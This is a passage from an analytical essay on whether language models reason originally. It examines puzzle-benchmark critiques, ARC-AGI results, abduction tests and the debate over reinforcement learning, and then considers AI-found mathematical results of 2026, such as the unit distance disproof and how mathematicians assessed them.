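Critics also found faults in the experiment. Alex Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, add that a Tower of Hanoi move takes about 8 tokens to write. Thirteen discs need 8,191 moves, or about 65,500 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. Even without that limit, a model that gets each move right 99.99 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of completing the thirteen-disc puzzle.

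These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse at eight discs, where the solution takes only about 2,000 tokens. If a model solves seven discs (127 moves) nearly 80 per cent of the time and its errors occur at a steady rate, it should solve eight discs more than 60 per cent of the time. The collapse may be partly due to models stopping early. Lawsen quoted one that stopped listing moves because the pattern was clear and the answer was getting long, which fits the finding that models wrote less as the puzzles became harder.

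Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests in July 2025. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs. But on the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could write the solution in stages.

Tools make a large difference. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini River Crossing puzzles without tools, and it failed all but the trivial ones, sometimes answering that solvable puzzles were impossible. When it could run code, it solved one with 20 pairs and a boat that held four. Its first method was wrong, but simulating the crossing exposed the error, and it switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, an older model without a trained chain of thought, also wrote code for a wrong method but did not detect the mistake. This is a case study of a few runs, not a measurement,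 but it shows a model revising its own approach. The original experiment could not have shown this because it checked lists of moves.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They asked the model for one move at a time and chose each move by repeated votes. People had supplied the strategy and divided up the task, so the result is not evidence of original reasoning by the model. But it does show that a system built from LLMs can follow an algorithm reliably.

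### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that recall would help as little as possible. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a chess player that needed a hundred games to learn is more intelligent than an equally good one that needed a hundred million.

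An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "remove everything except the largest shape", and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that people solved 64 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles on average. GPT-3 had scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown.

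ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses rules that interact in more complicated ways, and the average person in its trials solved about 60 per cent of the tasks. In March 2026, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) put LLMs below 20 per cent and inferred that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are independent abilities. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also holds a contest for systems that work offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026.

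A high score does not always indicate general ability. In Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a transformer with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles for at most a few hours, solved about 76 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. It solved only 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 and was not built to do anything else. Large models may have had special preparation too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a Gemini 3 model that used the puzzles' standard code of digits for colours in its reasoning, though the code had not been given to it. Its training data evidently included many such puzzles. This does not show that the data included the hidden test puzzles, but they were more familiar to the model than Chollet intended.

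ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games in March 2026. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many moves the player needs:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI scores 1 per cent on a level if it takes 100 moves and a person takes 10. When the test came out, people had solved all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Chollet said soon afterwards that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*), and the models then improved rapidly.

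| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the maker's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

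The two columns differ because the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it grows long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's rule for what is fair: general features open to every user are acceptable, but software built for the test is not. The rule makes sense because hand-built software can do some of the reasoning in the model's place. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game with software tailored to that game, but zero with the same approach on an unfamiliar one. General memory features do not have this problem. A person who forgot her train of thought after every move would also play badly, so the right-hand column is the better comparison with people. The standard set-up is better for comparing different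 companies' models.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. At launch, The Decoder described the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. The baseline has since become easier, but that change is far too small to explain a rise from under 1 per cent to nearly 100. Astra used a compact notation of its own to write down the rules it had inferred, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

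By the standard Chollet announced beforehand, this is real progress. It also qualifies Dwarkesh Patel's claim that people are far better than models at learning a new game, at least for simple, turn-based games. But the score counts only moves within the game. It leaves out computation and everything the model learned beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence includes. People also bring years of experience to a new game, but they have read far less text. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, since the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. Its next test, planned for early 2027, is meant to require new ideas rather than the application of known ones.

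### Finding the hidden cause

Working out the rules of a game involves abduction, or proposing an explanation for what one observes. Sceptics often name this as the kind of reasoning that LLMs lack. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes a purer test of it. A program called Elenchos takes a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which all computation consists of applying functions to arguments. Elenchos may then secretly change one or more of the system's rules. The model has to decide whether the system has changed and, if so, which changes explain its behaviour.

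Suppose, for example, that a faulty calculator gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4. Anyone who knows that the answer should be 14 can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the calculator is adding before it multiplies or working from left to right. Typing 2 × 3 + 4 would distinguish the two, because adding first gives 14 and working from left to right gives 10. If two rules have changed, the effect of one may hide the effect of the other.

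Steiglechner and colleagues found that leading models often detected that a system had changed but had difficulty identifying how. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Longer reasoning seemed to help only a little, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

*AbductionBench* (2026) includes results that fit this pattern. On a test with everyday stories, the mid-sized model Qwen-3.5-27B chose the right explanation from a list 92 per cent of the time when it used a chain of thought. When it had to write the explanation itself, it scored 53 per cent, with another LLM as the judge. Some of that gap may exist because the judge marked down good explanations that differed from the expected one, but the model still finds it easier to recognise an explanation than to produce one.

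This is better evidence for the sceptics than the Tower of Hanoi, because finding a hidden cause is much closer to what a scientist does. But mechanics and doctors also normally notice that something is wrong before they know why, so the size of the gap means little until people try the same problems. The Elenchos results also predate GPT-6 Astra. And engineers can build the missing discipline into a system. In July 2026 an LLM-based agent called Tycho, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, solved all the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It can have a separate component write a program that simulates the game, and it tests that program for errors before planning with it. Anyone can study the public games, so the score is weaker evidence than the method.

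### Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

Most models that did well on these tests had gone through RLVR. Some researchers think this training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already do. If so, RLVR could never take a model beyond the abilities it gained in pretraining.

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

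pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This measures how reliable a model is when k = 1, and how many problems it can solve at all when k is large. For example, on a test of two problems, a pretrained model might solve the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After RLVR, it might solve the first in 90 per cent of attempts but never solve the second.

| Attempts (k) | Pretrained model | After RLVR |
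|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The curves cross because training has made the model more reliable on one problem and less reliable on the other. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found such crossings when they compared pretrained models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR versions were ahead when k was small, but the pretrained models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. With up to 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, one pretrained model solved every problem that its RLVR version solved, plus four more. Yue's team also found that the pretrained models already gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the RLVR versions wrote. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions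 did enable it to solve new problems.

One objection to this evidence is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of hitting the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue's team checked some of the solutions by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined. In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and an LLM judged its reasoning to be correct too. By this measure, the RLVR model beat the base model on AIME at every number of attempts they tried.

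Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that the earlier RLVR runs had been too short and too narrow. In their ProRL experiment of May 2025, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, with measures to stop it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded nearly every time, while the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The trained model also did well on a type of puzzle it had not been trained on. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong, mostly in mathematics, which helps reconcile the results with Yue's. However, the starting model was not purely pretrained, because it had already learned from the solutions of a larger model trained by reinforcement learning.

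Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in September 2025. They invented functions that alter strings of letters and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied one function to the result of another, after which it could solve longer chains than it had practised on. Ordinary training on worked examples of the same problems did not give it this ability. With reinforcement learning, the model had learned to combine things it knew, which is the lowest degree of originality that counts here.

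The two positions are closer than they seem. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts a pretrained model would write any proof. So saying that the pretrained model could already write a proof means little without saying how many attempts it would need. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the pretrained model has a one in ten chance of finding each. It will complete the proof, on average, once in ten billion attempts. If RLVR on easier problems raises the chance for each step to nine in ten, the model will complete the proof 35 per cent of the time. Training has only made each step more likely, as Yue's side would say, yet the model can now produce a proof that nobody would have obtained from it before.

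Yue's results still give good reason to doubt that short RLVR runs on familiar kinds of problems add much. They do not establish a limit on RLVR in general, and they come from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

### What a test with known answers can measure

Failures on these tests reveal particular weaknesses, such as trusting every number in a question or abandoning a long list of moves. They have been much less reliable for predicting future performance. Models went from scoring below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly solving it in under six months, and the survey that inferred a lasting divide from the ARC-AGI-2 scores was out of date by the summer.

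In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a review of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn that gains in performance may come from prompting, the software that checks answers or the structure of a particular test, rather than from better general reasoning. The small Cognizant model is an extreme example of such a gain.

Controlled tests are also limited, however well designed, because the tester must already know the answer or have a way to check it. Such a test can show that a model found something new to the model itself, in Boden's sense, and perhaps that it combined known methods in a new way. But the tester cannot easily score a concept they have never thought of, because its value depends on what other people later do with it. Evidence that a model can produce such concepts has to come from problems that nobody has solved.

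## Have language models produced original mathematics?

Early in 2025, the AI researcher Cole Wyeth argued that LLMs could not do novel research. He accepted that they could solve problems they had not seen before, but only by standard methods. A year later Martin Hairer, who won the 2014 Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, told a worried high-school student that mathematics was quite safe. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that he had seen no plausible example of an LLM producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept".

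Hairer had some evidence for this from First Proof, a test he had just started with several other mathematicians. The questions came from their own unpublished research, so no model could have read the answers. In early single-attempt runs, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think struggled with many of the questions. Hairer was sometimes impressed by how a model combined known arguments, but he found that it explained the easy parts at length and rushed through the crucial part.

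Models soon did better, solving more than half of the first set of problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a second set, and four AI systems between them passed seven of the ten problems, as Carolyn Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

These were small, well-defined questions. Lauren Williams, another of the project's founders, divides research into finding a big question, devising a framework that breaks it into smaller ones, and answering those. First Proof tests only the last step, because it is the easiest to mark. Solving a famous open problem also requires devising the framework, so the results of 2026 are a better test of what Wyeth and Hairer said.

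### The record of 2026

In March Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth praised a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and expected to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). In May a model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

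Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that on 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, if a transformation of space is given by polynomials, and the determinant that measures how it stretches volumes is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial transformation must undo it. Alpöge's example shows that this is false in three dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked that the example is very quick to check, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

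On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000 on each, according to Willison (2026). In September its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

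OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts, which the company grouped into 372 problems out of about 4,000 the model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. It puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent, while *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives 127 problems, or 34 per cent. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

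Three more results followed within weeks.

- On 26 October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It held that the time needed must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's algorithm takes 2^(o(n)) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n.
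- On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean.
- On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers both add up products of entries, one from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The signs allow a fast method of calculation, and the proofs show that the permanent has none. therandomarchivist, in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, gives the length of Anthropic's paper as 70 pages, with about 73,000 lines of Lean.

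To judge how original a language model's solution is, we have to examine the proof, because a list of famous problems shows only that the models can solve hard ones. The unit distance proof is the best one to examine because several leading mathematicians have explained how it works and where its ideas came from.

### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved that the number cannot exceed a constant times n^(4/3), and nobody had improved much on either bound since.

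The new construction is easier to follow after Erdős's, which uses a grid of points with whole-number coordinates. Two points that differ by *a* in one direction and *b* in the other are √(*a*² + *b*²) apart. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Counting signs and order, these give 16 steps of length √65, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at that distance, compared with four at distance one. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances.

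The two ways of writing 65 come from its factors in the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i the square root of −1. There, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives, for example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of choices. Multiplying 65 by 17 gives 1,105, and every point then has 32 partners.

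But each prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid needs more points. With t primes of about size T, a point has roughly 2^t partners and the grid needs roughly T^t points, so the number of partners is about

n^(log 2 / log T).

There are a limited number of small primes, so getting more partners means using larger ones. T then grows and the exponent falls towards zero, which is why Erdős's gain was so small.

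OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with numbers from larger number fields. A number field consists of the fractions, roots of some polynomial, and every number obtained from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members, so the field behind the Gaussian integers has degree 2. In a suitable field of degree D, a prime splits into D factors, which form D/2 pairs, and so offers 2^(D/2) choices instead of two. The number of points needed rises to about T^(Dt/2).

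Dividing one logarithm by the other gives the same exponent as before, log 2 / log T, but a larger field provides a second way to make n grow. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao explains that Erdős kept the degree fixed and added primes, which forces T to increase. The model kept the same few primes and increased the degree without limit, so T and the exponent stay fixed.

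To make this work, the model had to get the points back into the plane. A number in one of these fields has D/2 images among the complex numbers, like the shadows a solid object casts when lit from different sides. The model chose fields in which, if one image of a number has size one, all its images do. One can then collect the numbers whose images all lie within a certain distance of zero and plot one image of each. Most unit steps from one of these points lead to another point in the collection.

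A harder obstacle is that numbers in fields of high degree usually factorise in more than one way. The class number measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and if it grew too fast, it would cancel the gain. The model's proof therefore needed an infinite series of fields in which the class number grows slowly enough and the same primes always split completely. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that infinite towers of such fields exist, and later number theorists had shown how to make chosen primes split at every level. The remaining step resembles a 2007 argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. If there are far more products of factors than classes, many products must fall into the same class, and comparing these gives the numbers of size one that the construction needs.

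The model's own paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, proves that some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances for a fixed δ above zero, but does not calculate δ. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014, and Tao's post puts the best value as of July at about 0.0358. The true limit lies between that and 1/3. According to ScienceAlert, Sawin's version has more unit distances than the grid only from around 10^2,000,000 points, far too many to draw.

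### What was new in it

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by individual comments from Alon, Bloom and colleagues. They trace the proof's main tools to earlier papers. Mathematicians had already used infinite towers of fields to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions, where high-dimensional lattices are the obvious thing to try. They identify the novelty as letting the degree of the fields grow without limit in a problem about a flat plane.

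Sawin explains why this was not obvious beforehand, though it may look so in hindsight. Anyone generalising Erdős's grid would first try another fixed field, and every fixed field gives Erdős's bound again. So there is no sign that the choice of field matters and no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

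Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says that to find the proof, a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something most experts believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough about towers of fields to recognise that existing theory could supply them. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample in about as much time as they spent studying the model's, if someone had asked them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to ask.

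Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. His short list for this proof is to look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and then try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The last hint came from Sawin, who thought it would probably not be quite enough. An expert without a k-bit hint can try all 2^k possibilities, which is feasible if k is small. Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed much longer hints, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

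A sceptic would be partly right to credit the proof to patience and wide reading, but the model also had to choose its own direction. Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, found that it had spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture, contrary to the prevailing belief that it was true. It tried ideas from many areas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. In one passage it suggested that the enormous degree of some constructions might be a source of counterexamples, and concluded, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar concludes that such models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

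The proof clearly meets the minimum for original reasoning, which is a non-trivial new combination of known methods. It also contradicts Wyeth's claim, unless "standard methods" covers any previously used method. Whether it ranks higher on the scale depends on what other mathematicians have been able to do with it.

### What people did with the idea

They used it before the end of the month. For a finite set A of n numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members and AA the set of all products. The numbers from 1 to n have only 2n − 1 different sums but many products, while the powers of 2 from 1 to 2^(n−1) have only 2n − 1 different products but about n²/2 sums. The sum-product conjecture, which Erdős made in the 1970s, held that for any large set A, at least one of A + A and AA must have close to n² members.

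Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, built sets of n real numbers whose pairwise sums and pairwise products each take at most n^(2−c) distinct values, where c is a small positive constant. They multiplied a collection of numbers that behaves well under addition by another that behaves well under multiplication. This nearly works in the ordinary integers, but the second collection is too sparse there. They could make it dense enough in number fields of growing degree. They say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try such fields, and that the proof itself was "almost entirely human-generated". They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board, and it suggested one short lemma.

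Their method requires increasing the degree. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) proves that no construction of this kind can work inside a single number field. In June, Carl Schildkraut, one of Bloom's co-authors on the disproof, found further examples with Oliver Roche-Newton and Audie Warren in *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026). The mathematician Cosmin Pohoata has named the technique "vertical amplification", in contrast to Erdős's "horizontal" method of adding primes.

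The blog Computational Complexity (2026) said that the ideas needed for the sum-product proof by Bloom and his co-authors already existed, but the right combination was hard to find. Gowers and Bloom describe the model's proof in almost exactly the same way. Nobody suggests that Bloom and his co-authors did no original reasoning, so it would be inconsistent to deny the model originality on the same grounds.

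The model therefore gave combinatorial geometry what amounts to a new method, though number theorists had used close relatives of it elsewhere. It did not introduce a mathematical concept comparable to that of a group. Bloom similarly thinks the proof shows that number theory is much more useful for such questions than people had suspected, but he notes that the proof contains no powerful new geometric tool.

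### Counterexamples and proofs

Gowers first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it, because he thought a machine might stumble on a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof would have required a major new idea. If AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, there would be good reason to doubt how far they are evidence of reasoning.

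Counterexamples are a minority of the AI results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release had a similar share, with 78 counterexamples among its 372 problems, or 21 per cent.

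How often papers mention a problem measures its fame, which is only loosely related to how much originality its solution needs. Some of the positive results look more creative than the unit distance disproof. One of Roman Sauer's favourite tricks, which he invented, is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", where he had not thought to apply it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative".

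The October release also included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that became thinner the further up they looked, but the model excluded them from a strip of constant width. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who did this would have won "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understand the "clever new ideas" in these papers will be able to do many new things with them.

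In May, Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than expected. The Decoder reports in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that a model twice solved, at the first attempt, something he had long worked on. This gave him more reason by the summer to expect such results.

### Successes without failures

Gary Marcus objected in October that because the companies do not disclose their methods, nobody can tell whether the results will generalise. He has a point about disclosure, since OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October problems and did not say which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. Tao made a broader complaint in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. As Adamczewski and Bloom summarise it, companies announce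 successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and do not reveal how much human experts helped. It is also hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to meet most of these complaints. They fixed a list of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, which Bloom had chosen for interest and difficulty. They gave each of five AI models $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, with no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

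OpenAI's internal model had some success on about 9 per cent of its 4,000 problems, and complete success on about 6 per cent. Since it failed on about nine in ten, the ones it solved may be those with an overlooked short cut. In the remarks on the unit distance proof, Daniel Litt suggests that such short cuts may survive because specialists have settled on a wrong belief, or because the solution uses ideas from a field they don't know. But success on even a few per cent of problems that specialists had failed to solve is enough to refute the claim that LLMs never reason originally. The success rate measures how reliable the ability is, and most mathematicians would also solve very few of the 68.

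The results generalise within mathematics. The October manuscripts cover seventeen branches, and OpenAI says that a general-purpose model produced the unit distance proof without special training for mathematics. The ability may not extend to other kinds of work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

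Jay Kruer argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that mathematics suits LLMs better than most office work does. An open conjecture is already a precise specification, which mathematicians have examined for decades, and Lean can check whether a proof meets it. Most office work has neither advantage. Writing an exact specification can take more work than doing the job, and without one, models tend to follow a request literally but miss its purpose. Kruer concludes that in most fields an LLM will remain like a talented intern who needs supervision.

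This is a serious argument about how far AI will automate work, but it does not count against the originality of the proofs, because Lean checks a line of argument but does not choose it. Kruer also suspects that the mathematical results depend more on running many agents at once than on how well each one reasons. That does not fit the October release, in which the model used the equivalent of about three hours of publicly available computing per solution. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per solution and say this rules out enormous teams of agents.

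### Did language models do it alone?

The results differ a great deal in how much help the model had.

| Result | How it was found |
|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | One general-purpose model produced the proof in a single attempt |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours |
| Release of 6 October | One model, mostly with a single prompt per problem |
| 3-SAT, Anthropic's version (October) | An internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input |
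| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude worked with Alpöge, who guided the early stages |

The unit distance proof is the clearest case. According to OpenAI (2026), the model produced it without software for searching through proof strategies, and outside mathematicians checked it. People later improved the write-up, but nobody could attribute the main idea to a proof checker or a large group of agents. The proof still doesn't show that scaling up pretraining is enough, because it came from a reasoning model that was trained further after pretraining.

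The October results are almost as clear. According to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model was prompted to resolve the problem even if it was "open", and the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was one of the few that needed more than one prompt.

Navier–Stokes is the weakest case, both because of the 10,000 agents and because the source of the central idea is disputed. OpenAI says it took up the Millennium Prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed more to the central idea than OpenAI's account implies. On 20 November he and Alpöge released a stronger result, also with a great deal of help from AI, in which the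 fluid reaches infinite speed without any outside force. The other results do not depend on Navier–Stokes, so a sceptic can exclude it without much effect on the argument.

In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the proof as a collaboration in which he supplied the direction and Claude supplied many of the later ideas. He steered the work towards combining two very different ideas that appeared in a simplified setting, and found the right situation in which to imitate them. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example concerns Sergei Stepanov's proof of an easier relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on how many times over a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting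 led Alpöge and Claude to consider imitating repeated vanishing with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using a chain of √X links for a sum of length X over the primes.

### New theorems and new theories

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist known for building new theories, said in October that AI has not built one. This is the most important limit on the record. The models have proved new results, but none of those described here has yet produced a concept on which other mathematicians build theories. Hairer's remark in February was about a new "idea and/or concept". The unit distance proof supplied a new idea by any ordinary standard, but his remark may still be true of concepts.

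Scholze's objection does not support the broader claim that LLMs only recombine what they have read, because very few mathematicians build theories either. It also describes what the models have done so far, not what they can do. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories and formulating definitions too, but he gave no evidence.

The Riemann proof could be the exception. In March, Tao said that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude's proof contains one or the other. Alpöge describes the proof as carrying Stepanov's argument over to the whole numbers, which sounds more like a new connection, but he also says that it contains far more mathematics than he had expected.

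Nobody can yet say whether the Claude-Alpöge proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains original mathematics, because nobody has read all 17 million lines of its code. Its correctness is not in doubt, but the code does not explain why the hypothesis is true. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers, and that the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared their "full confidence" in it.

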